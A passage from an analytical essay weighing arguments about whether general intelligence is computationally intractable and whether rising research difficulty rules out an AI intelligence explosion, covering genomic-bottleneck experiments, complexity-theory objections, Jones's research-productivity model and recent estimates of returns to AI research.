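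They used a large network to perform a task and a much smaller one to act as its genome. In the simplest experiment, the small network took a ten-digit binary label for each of two neurons in the large network and output the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair set all the connections in the large network.

To train the small network, the researchers briefly trained the large one on its task and then adjusted the small one to reproduce the resulting connections. They rebuilt the large network from this approximation and repeated the process, for 500 rounds in the digit experiment. They tested how well a newly built large network performed before any training of its own.

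| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Performance before training | Ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting small photographs into ten classes | About 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | About 3.3 million | 492-fold | Close to the trained level | Roughly double its starting score |

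Guessing would score 10% on the digits and the photographs. Shuffling the generated connections reduced digit recognition to 10%, so the small network had captured where each connection belongs as well as the spread of their strengths. In BeamRider, performance held up until compression reached about 3,500-fold.

Compression sometimes improved the result. Ordinary networks that learned to move a simulated cheetah often made it tumble or slide on its back. The networks compressed through the bottleneck made it run normally from the first attempt, and they adapted sooner when the researchers increased gravity by half.

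But the bottleneck gave networks a head start without making them learn faster. On the photographs, compressed networks began at a higher score and improved along the same curve as ordinary ones. A genome from the digit task even slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) mentions another group that tried to use a genomic bottleneck to improve how networks learn, but found it difficult to optimise everything together.

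The tasks are also very small compared with what a brain does, and 3,500-fold compression is far short of 600,000-fold. Bigger networks may allow more compression, since each label needs only one extra binary digit when the number of neurons doubles. But it is unclear whether a small genome could still produce good connections at that size.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) addresses Novella's objection more directly. The researchers built networks from a chain of identical modules. One task was to report whether the last *n* digits of a stream contained an odd or even number of ones, for every *n* up to a limit that rose as the chain grew. Earlier work had shown that copying both the modules and the connections between them didn't work, much as Novella would expect. So the researchers trained a generator, with three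 layers of 16 units, to produce those connections.

With direct training, the number of parameters grows in proportion to task length and to the square of module size. With the generator, it stayed almost constant as the task got longer, and the networks handled tasks up to a limit of 40. The connections it produced were very similar across modules but not identical. In this small case, a short description was enough to specify modules that are "not simply repeated". *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) sets a harder problem, in which one compact generator must produce a working network at each of several ages.

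### Short designs can be hard to find

The genome argument counters one version of the claim that intelligence is complex, which is that somebody would have to specify a brain piece by piece. People are born able to learn what people learn, and the inherited part of the design takes up less than a gigabyte, plus whatever information is needed to replace the cell's chemistry. This limit doesn't apply to the size of a trained AI model. Zador points out that training an artificial network has to do what evolution and individual learning both do for a person, so the finished model contains some of what a person gets from the genome and some of what they get from experience.

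A small design can still be hard to find. The smaller of the two digit-recognition genomes contains 613 numbers, but the researchers found genomes like it by training a network a thousand times larger, on 10,000 images in every round. Our wiring rules evolved over hundreds of millions of years, through selection among what Zador puts at countless quadrillions of animals.

An encryption key of only 16 bytes can be hopeless to guess, because there are 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes specify one design out of 2<sup>200,000,000</sup>. Nobody would search those designs blindly, so the difficulty of finding the right one depends on how much guidance the searcher gets along the way, which description length doesn't measure.

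## Whether intelligence is computationally intractable

A search can take impractically long even when each candidate is easy to check. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 round trips, which a computer checking a billion per second would finish almost instantly. The same computer would need 44 seconds for 15 cities, about two years for 20, and about 10 million years for 25. Cleverer methods are much faster, but the worst-case running time of every known method that guarantees the shortest trip still grows exponentially with the number of cities.

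Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as the square or the cube. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, which means that if it were tractable, so would be every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe it is not tractable, a conjecture they write as P ≠ NP. Various writers have used these ideas to argue that nobody could design a mind from scratch, that each better mind is disproportionately harder to design, or that even a superhuman mind could do little more than people can.

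### A design that evolution hit on by luck

In the forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design*, Squark conjectures that the work needed to find a highly intelligent program grows exponentially with the program's length. Squark argues by analogy, and called the case "handwaving" in the comments. AGI would be a "magic wand", because anyone who had it could give it every other problem to solve, and complexity theory gives many reasons to doubt that efficient universal solvers exist. An idealised method of finding patterns in data, which tries every possible program up to some limit, also takes exponentially long.

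If intelligence is computationally intractable, it is hard to explain how evolution produced it with limited resources. Squark answers that evolution was extraordinarily lucky. In a big enough universe, even a very unlikely event will happen on some planet, and observers will exist only where it does. To account for the speed of human evolution, the post splits intelligence into two modules. Natural selection can improve the easy module. The hard module contains most of the complexity and appeared by a fluke, probably in a chimp-like ancestor, after which selection quickly adapted the easy module to it. Engineers couldn't repeat the fluke, so they would have to copy the hard module from human brains and could improve only the easy one.

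The evidence for such a fluke is thin. Commenters pointed out that dolphins, octopuses and some birds are quite intelligent without being close relatives of ours, which leaves less for a single lucky step to explain. Another commenter noted that computers of the time already beat people at chess and at scheduling deliveries, which chimps cannot do, but could not match a wolf at finding its way through a forest. This suggested that, if anything, the step from worm to chimp was harder than the step from chimp to human. Squark later added a note calling the post's treatment of luck and observers "unforgivably oversimplified".

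Squark also gave theorem proving as an example of creative work that AI could not do. AI systems now prove important theorems, and nobody had to extract anything from a brain to build them. The fluke could still be real, because these systems learned from human writing, which is the hard module's output, and so may have copied the module indirectly. But copying it this way didn't require anyone to reverse engineer the brain, which was the post's reason for expecting a long and expensive project.

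### A proof about learning

The cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a formal proof that nobody can feasibly build human-like AI by training it on data. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect perfect data on what people do and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Ingenia must find a program *A*, below a given size, for which

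$$\Pr_{s \sim D_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here *s* is a situation drawn from *D*, the distribution of human situations and behaviour, and *n* is the number of bits needed to describe it. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B<sub>s</sub>* contains those that a person might show in *s*. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random guess succeeds. The margin ε(*n*) can be very small, but it can't shrink exponentially as *n* grows. If people might show 5 of 100 possible behaviours, a random guess succeeds 5% of the time, and Ingenia's program must do only slightly better.

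The proof relies on a puzzle that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The solver receives many strings of bits, each paired with a single extra bit, and a guarantee that one of two things is true: either a short, fast program can always predict the extra bit from the string, or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The puzzle is to determine which. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could solve the puzzle by running the method repeatedly on these pairs and checking whether any resulting program beat a coin toss on new ones. Since no fast method can solve the puzzle, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's method cannot exist. They say that any AI built in the near future is a "decoy" that gets exponentially many situations wrong.

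Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that this proof requires a learning method to handle any pairs that a fast program can generate, including the output of a cipher, whereas human behaviour is one particular distribution with a lot of structure. Chess players, for example, follow the rules. The proof shows only that no method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. If "human behaviour" is replaced by "labels for photographs", the same proof implies that computers cannot learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, but neural networks learned to do that in 2012. It would even rule out learning whether an image is brighter than some fixed level.

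The objection succeeds. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real task must be at least as hard as the imaginary one, because Ingenia's perfect data make the imaginary one easier. But demanding a method that copes with every distribution makes the imaginary task harder, so its difficulty sets no minimum for the real one. Repairing the proof would require finding an unlearnable part of human behaviour that matters for intelligence. Guerzhoy considers people who encrypt messages with a secret random key. Nobody could learn to predict what they write, but a machine could be intelligent without predicting it. As Guerzhoy acknowledges, none of this proves that human-like behaviour is learnable.

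Even if the theorem were sound, it would have limited bearing on takeoff, because it concerns imitating human behaviour. A machine could design better chips than any engineer while behaving nothing like a person. Van Rooij and colleagues extend their conclusion to reasoning and problem-solving, arguing that these also have to deal with an unlimited range of situations, but that extension relies on the same theorem.

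### Evolution's computation

Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that if producing minds is intractable, either P = NP or humans are the result of an exponentially unlikely event. Squark accepted the unlikely event, while Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP. A less drastic explanation for our existence is possible, because intractability describes how the computation required grows as problems get larger without limit, whereas a human-level mind is one problem of one size. Squark agreed with a commenter that human-level AI might be feasible even if the computation required grows exponentially.

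The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* uses evolution to set an upper bound on how hard general intelligence is to produce. It argues that blind mutation produced general reasoning in a brain of about a litre that runs on some 10 watts, so the algorithms "can't be too complicated in an absolute sense". A commenter replied that evolution had an unimaginable amount of computation, so the bound may be too loose to be useful.

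In a 2020 report on AI timelines, Cotra estimated the total computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra multiplied roughly 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second, for all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment, by the roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds since neurons first evolved, which gives about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI and one of the largest with a public estimate, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Evolution's total is about 200 trillion times as large. If the largest training runs have since grown a hundredfold, the ratio is still about two trillion.

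This comparison may understate the computation needed to rerun evolution. Cotra counted only what nervous systems compute, but a rerun would also have to simulate the bodies and surroundings that determined which animals survived. And if intelligence did need a lucky step, evolution on most planets would use as much computation as it did on Earth without producing intelligence, so Earth's total would be lower than the expected amount needed.

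But evolution was also very inefficient at producing intelligence, because it selected for reproductive success. An animal's life affects the next generation mainly through how many offspring it leaves, whereas training adjusts billions of numbers in a network after every batch of examples. Developers also start with networks that people designed and text that people wrote, so they already have many of evolution's results. The models that prove theorems today needed less than a trillionth of evolution's computation. The figure of 10<sup>41</sup> operations is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it will take to add whatever these models still lack.

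### When each mind designs the next

Naam's early argument against an intelligence explosion needs only the weaker assumption that difficulty rises faster than intelligence. Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* compares designing minds with modelling molecules. Chemists can buy trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, but they still can't do exact calculations for anything with more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods need an amount of computation that grows with the square of the problem's size.

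Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence *I* takes *I*<sup>2</sup> units of work, and that a designer of intelligence *I* can do *I* units. If a team of intelligence 1 builds an AI of intelligence 2, the AI can do two units of work, so it can design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, which is roughly 70% of its own. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern quotes Naam's conclusion that this is "not escape velocity."

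The calculation is inconsistent, because a team of intelligence 1 could do only one unit of work in this model, but building its AI, with intelligence 2, must have taken four. If designers can do four units of work for each unit of their intelligence, the AI can do eight and design a mind of intelligence √8, or about 2.83, which is 41% more intelligent than itself. After that the gains shrink, and intelligence levels off at 4. The version of the post on Naam's own site has 40% more intelligent where Gwern's quotation has 70%. A follow-up post by Naam describes a reader's spreadsheet in which a designer of intelligence 1 can likewise build a mind of intelligence 2. Almost every nonlinear assumption the reader tried made progress level off.

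In this calculation, intelligence levels off because each designer starts from nothing. Gwern objects that an AI can at least copy itself, which gives it a mind 100% as intelligent as its own at almost no cost. Suppose that a designer starts from its own design and does only the extra work. The new mind's intelligence *J* is then given by

$$J^2 = I^2 + 4I$$

| Assumption | First AI | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | In the long run |
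|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start afresh, one unit of work per unit of intelligence | 2 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.04 | Falls to 1 |
| Start afresh, four units | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 3.83 | Levels off at 4 |
| Improve the existing design, four units | 2 | 3.46 | 5.08 | 6.80 | 8.57 | Gains almost 2 each time, without limit |

If difficulty again rises with the square of intelligence, intelligence now grows almost linearly, as it does in Benthall's version of Bostrom's equation when recalcitrance rises with intelligence. It does not explode, but it has no ceiling. If difficulty rose with the cube of intelligence, or exponentially, progress would keep slowing but never stop. If difficulty rose more slowly than the square, progress would speed up.

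So Naam's conclusion depends on how fast difficulty rises, which can't be learned from chemistry, because the size of a molecule isn't a measure of intelligence and the square law was only an analogy. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, compares the question to the Drake equation for the number of alien civilisations, whose terms nobody knows precisely enough to settle the answer.

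The calculation also assumes fixed resources. Naam left out hardware improvements, and Gwern points out that an AI facing a harder step could use more computers. We would need measurements from AI research to know whether the extra computing power would outpace the extra difficulty.

### How much room there is above people

A machine could be cleverer than people and still gain little from it, if the problems worth solving are so hard that extra cleverness barely helps. Gwern sets out this argument in steps in order to attack it:

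1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to hard classes, such as NP-hard problems.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks unless they are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that became the best agent would make little difference.
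7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together do too.

Steps 1 and 2 wrongly treat the worst case as the usual one. Complexity results typically concern methods that must find the exact answer to every version of a problem. According to Gwern, programs have found exact solutions to travelling salesman problems with as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, a program had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the best possible length. People also change the problem to suit the machine, as when a warehouse puts barcodes on its floor so that robots can always determine their location.

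Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that some mathematical problems are so complicated that people who work on them need never fear for their jobs. In the same passage, he mentions that AI had already mastered chess and Go. Gwern replies that both games are hard in exactly the sense that Myhrvold thought would protect mathematicians.

Approximation has limits too. A commenter on *Computation complexity of AGI design* cited the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard. But this again concerns worst cases, so the instances that arise in practice may still be easy to approximate well.

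Cryptography is a harder case for Gwern's reply, because cryptographers deliberately choose puzzles that are hard in the typical case. *10 quick takes about AGI* says that some ciphers will probably defeat even a superintelligence, but that this probably wouldn't restrain it much. Gwern notes that spies usually get around ciphers, for example by stealing the key or tampering with the computer.

Chaotic systems set another limit, because tiny errors in measuring them grow until prediction fails. When a critic raised this, Gwern answered with a line attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Constant corrections can stop an unstable aircraft from tumbling, but the weather can't yet be controlled this way, and a more intelligent forecaster may be able to predict it only a few days further ahead than a less intelligent one.

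The success of approximation also partly supports the argument Gwern is attacking. If existing software finds a route within 0.05% of the best, a superintelligence has almost nothing left to gain on that task. Gwern rightly points out that a shipping company with thin profit margins would benefit greatly from removing its last 1 or 2% of inefficiency, but 2% is forty times the 0.05% that remains here. The room for improvement is similarly small wherever people or their programs are already close to the best possible result, but nobody has shown that they are close in scientific research or in designing new technology.

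Step 3 ignores differences in speed. Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty while one runs a thousand times faster because of better code, specialised chips or more machines. How much this helps depends on the task. If the computation needed grows with the square of the problem's size, a million times more computing power lets an agent solve problems a thousand times larger. If it doubles with every added element, the same increase allows only about 20 more elements. So Gwern's reply is strong for the first kind of task and weak for the second, where step 3 is roughly right unless the agent finds a shortcut.

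Steps 4 and 5 fail in any contest where small advantages add up. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of about 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, peaked at about 2882. Gwern calculates from the standard formula that Komodo would score 94% against Carlsen in single games. If every game had a winner, Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Small advantages also add up in long tasks where one mistake ruins everything. If a task has 50 steps, someone who gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 61% of the time, while someone who gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it about 95% of the time.

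Gwern also compares people with cats to show that returns can diminish and still have enormous consequences. People have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and each added neuron probably brought less than the one before, yet people went to the Moon. The comparison does show this, although people also had hands, language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge.

Gwern argues against step 7 that AI could change the world through numbers alone. To produce a human Go champion, a society has to try out millions of children and train the best for 15 years or more. A company that has trained one champion program can copy it onto another computer. The copies needn't solve any problem that a person couldn't, and their number is limited by the supply of chips and electricity, not by complexity theory.

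## Whether each improvement is harder than the last

Naam's toy calculation left open how fast difficulty rises as minds improve. Economists have measured rising difficulty in many kinds of research, and the philosopher David Thorstad uses their findings in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) to argue that an intelligence explosion is very unlikely.

The intelligence explosion Thorstad considers would continue until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim like this needs very strong evidence, because fast growth often levels off. World population growth, for example, has slowed since a 1960 model projected that the population would be infinite by 2026.

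### Fishing in a pond

Thorstad compares research to fishing without putting anything back. The easy fish in the shallows are caught first, and the rest are warier and live deeper, so each catch takes longer. For example, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Thorstad calls the difficulty "a feature of problems, not agents", because machines may do research faster than people but would still run out of easy discoveries.

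Much of the evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), which defines research productivity as a field's growth rate divided by its effective number of researchers. The density of computer chips grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but by the end it took 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. In cancer research, however, the years of life saved per publication rose until the mid-1980s before falling.

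Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on these findings, objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The first doubling added only the original density, and the next would add 32 million times as much, so later doublings unsurprisingly need more people. The objection to the word is fair, but it doesn't weaken Thorstad's argument, because his opponents predict growth that is at least exponential.

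### Thorstad's other reasons

Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If nine-tenths of the work of improving AI became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the process would be only ten times as fast. Thorstad expects some steps, such as mining materials and building chip factories, to be hard to speed up. Some hardware is also close to physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Such bottlenecks would stop growth from accelerating indefinitely. But a process ten times as fast would still make a decade of progress in a year, so bottlenecks are a better argument against Bostrom's 18-month model than against a fast takeoff.

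Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. If intelligence grew in proportion to computing power, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, because the number of transistors on the best chips grew by that factor.

But as Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithms of the odds of winning. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in rating, while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow tenfold every four years. Nobody has shown that either scale is the right one for intelligence, so Thorstad's comparison doesn't establish that intelligence grows slowly.

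Thorstad is more convincing when he criticises the arguments for an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he cited the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who differed fairly little from an average person in design ability but designed far more important systems. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, such as that an AI could learn from the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that such gains are possible but sees no reason they would continue through many rounds of improvement.

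### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones introduced a model in 1995 that weighs rising difficulty against growing research effort:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

*A* is the level of technology. For AI, it usually means how much useful work software gets out of a given amount of computing power. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is.

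The exponent λ represents duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β represents how much harder new ideas become to find. If β is 1, every doubling of *A* halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve. If β is 0, they can sustain the same percentage growth forever.

With a fixed number of researchers and any β above 0, percentage growth always slows. But if AI does all the research, better software also means more researchers. Ord sets *L* equal to *CA*, where *C* is the available computing power. If *C* stays fixed, the equation becomes

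$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{r}, \qquad r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

where *k* is a constant. When *r* is 0, growth is linear, as it nearly was in the version of Naam's calculation where each AI improves its own design. Between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. At exactly 1 it is exponential. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

In the table below, the first doubling always takes 4.5 months. This is roughly the recent pace of software progress according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

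| Value of *r* | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 39 months | About 12.5 years | Growth continues, but at an ever lower percentage rate |
| 1 | 4.5 months | About 3.4 years | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.39 | About two weeks | About 17 months | Infinite after 19 months, on paper |

Since *r* is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, researchers often report the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. It is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. If returns are above 1, each improvement speeds up research by more than the extra difficulty of the next improvement slows it down.

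Falling research productivity therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity fell in both chips and the wider economy, but they estimate β at 0.2 for chip density and 3.4 for the economy. Chip density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. If every doubling of density had also doubled the effort, progress would have accelerated, even though ideas were getting harder to find. In the wider economy, each doubling of effort brought only about 0.3 doublings of productivity, so progress would have slowed under the same feedback.

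The figures for chips somewhat overstate the case for an explosion. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. Returns would be lower if only the number of researchers grew. But Thorstad's evidence doesn't show whether AI research is more like chip design or the rest of the economy.

### Acceleration without infinity

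When *r* is above 1, the equation implies that *A* becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, and shows that even on paper it depends on the choice of equation. If

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\log A$$

then growth eventually outpaces every exponential, yet *A* is finite at every date. This could happen if, for example, *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from each other.

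A bigger problem is that these equations treat improvement as continuous. An AI has to finish building its successor, or an improved version of itself, before the improvement can help with the next round. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Suppose each round takes a year and adds the square of the current level. Starting at 2, the level rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million after four years. The corresponding continuous equation reaches infinity after six months. With yearly rounds, the level never becomes infinite, because only finitely many rounds happen before any date and each adds a finite amount.

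Infinite growth therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how this could happen. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so they take one year for the next doubling, half a year for the one after that, and so on:

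$$2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

Each round brings only one doubling, but infinitely many rounds fit before the end of the fourth year. The rounds don't have to halve in length for *A* to become infinite, but they must shrink fast enough for their total length to be finite. If they shrank in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total would grow without limit and *A* would never become infinite.

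If no doubling can take less than three months, the fourth doubling and every later one take three months each. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast. Growth is still fast after that, because their speed multiplies by 16 every year.

Ord thinks there is probably a minimum time that each round of improvement takes. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades, and improving the main stage of training takes months. Changing the software tools around a model can take seconds, but those changes alone would probably soon stop producing gains. Ord therefore expects an explosion, if there is one, to begin with growth at a human pace. Growth would then accelerate as AI shortens each round, settle at a faster exponential rate and finally level off.

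Growth rates could also keep rising without the level ever becoming infinite. If growth were 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, the level would still be finite at every date.

### Where growth could stop

Ord describes several ceilings on an AI's intelligence. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict every chaotic system. Energy and matter set a lower ceiling, because our solar system has only one star and expanding beyond it would be slow. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have limits far below those of other technologies. Training data may lack what an AI needs to learn some skills, and limitations in the first AI of the series might stop the improvements even earlier.

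Growing complexity could also slow the climb. Ord suggests that a system might strain under its own size or complexity, and represents this with a second term that works against growth:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f(A) - g(A)$$

Here *f* is the growth that would otherwise occur, and *g* is the drag. At first *g* is tiny, but at some level it cancels *f* and improvement stops. This could happen while the system is still far from optimal.

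This kind of complexity could slow the takeoff itself, but Ord offers no evidence about the level at which it would become the main constraint. A ceiling just above human level would prevent superintelligence, whereas one a thousand times higher might not affect the part of the takeoff that concerns most people.

Today's measurements can't establish where growth will stop, because returns may change later. Thorstad raised this objection to Chalmers's example of Turing. In Ord's version, returns above 1 over some range are evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 are evidence against it, but neither is conclusive.

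### Estimates for AI research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) then estimated the returns in three fields, using the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. Its central estimates were 1.26 for computer vision (90% interval 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21). The interval for reinforcement learning was wider, at 0.38 to 2.71.

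Chan and colleagues use these results to estimate how quickly progress could accelerate if AI did all the research. They average the estimates for the three fields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which give the *r* of 1.39 in the table above. With this *r*, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast as at the start after about 17 months.

The λ value of 1.40 is odd, because in Jones's model λ is at most 1, since extra researchers are assumed to get in each other's way. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. If λ were 1 and the returns stayed the same, the explosion would still happen, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

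The data have other weaknesses. Counting papers in one field misses ideas that come from elsewhere. Language models use "residual connections", for instance, which draw heavily on work in computer vision. If outside research grew more slowly than research in the field, Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns would be too low. But computing power also grew quickly over the same period, and some of the progress that looks like better software may have depended on it, which would make the estimates too high.

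Economists also tested Jones's model on economies in which research effort grew by a few per cent a year, but automation could increase research effort by orders of magnitude in a few years. The model puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

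### Capability and efficiency

Jones's model also treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible for AI because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

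Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks and considers two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. Tadepalli assumes a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of computing power.

Neither kind of progress is enough by itself. If AI needs less and less computing power but can never do a tenth of the tasks, people still have to do that tenth, and their speed eventually limits the pace of research. If AI learns to do more and more tasks but needs as much computing power as before for each one, developers have to spread the same supply over more tasks, so the total amount of research soon stops rising.

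Both kinds of progress therefore need returns above 1. Tadepalli calculates the return for AI efficiency by dividing its growth rate by the growth rate of research staff at leading companies. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, those rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio is 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli estimates it from the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take people. This length has doubled about every four months since 2023, and better software accounts for a little under half of the growth. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling in task length automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The returns are 3.45, so each doubling of research effort would raise the limit set by human-only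 tasks about 11-fold.

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times.

| Condition | Central estimate of returns | 95% interval | Share of draws that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns above 1 | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns above 1 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both above 1, so an explosion occurs | | | 49% |

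Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and the data behind those ranges are poor. A firmer finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80% of the draws. The share of draws that produced an explosion rose from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

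Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency progress, which range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The lowest comes from a group that retrained old network designs with and without particular innovations. The group accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training, and only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. If the 2.6-fold gain is the relevant figure, efficiency returns are about 0.1 and software alone could not produce an explosion.

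Some of the model's omissions make an explosion look less likely than it may be. In the model, AI never automates all research, although some experts expect it to come close within a few years. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, this would appear in the model only as greater efficiency on one task. The most important omission makes an explosion look more likely than it may be, because Tadepalli counts the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments.

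### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test new ideas by training models, and a larger workforce may have to share the same chips. Ho and Whitfill consider a simple case in which computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input and labour for one-third. With computing power fixed, doubling the number of researchers multiplies research effort by only 2<sup>1/3</sup>, an increase of about 26%. This divides the returns by three, so 1.89 becomes 0.63 and 1.26 becomes 0.42. All of their estimates then fall below 1.

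That case assumes that labour can replace computing power to a limited extent. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far it can in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave conflicting answers. Chan and colleagues take the data as evidence that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, but a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

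Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, and correcting this makes an explosion look more likely. It also finds that they overlooked how much innovations depend on scale, which makes a shortage of computing power more serious. Two researchers at the AI evaluation group METR (2026) discuss several other reasons an acceleration could fade, such as a lack of training data. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

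AI could also help increase the supply of computing power. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback between research fields and from economic growth to research budgets. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. Ord's point about generation times applies to this infinite growth. Since factories and power stations take years to build, this feedback is too slow to produce a takeoff in months by itself.

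### What rising difficulty can rule out

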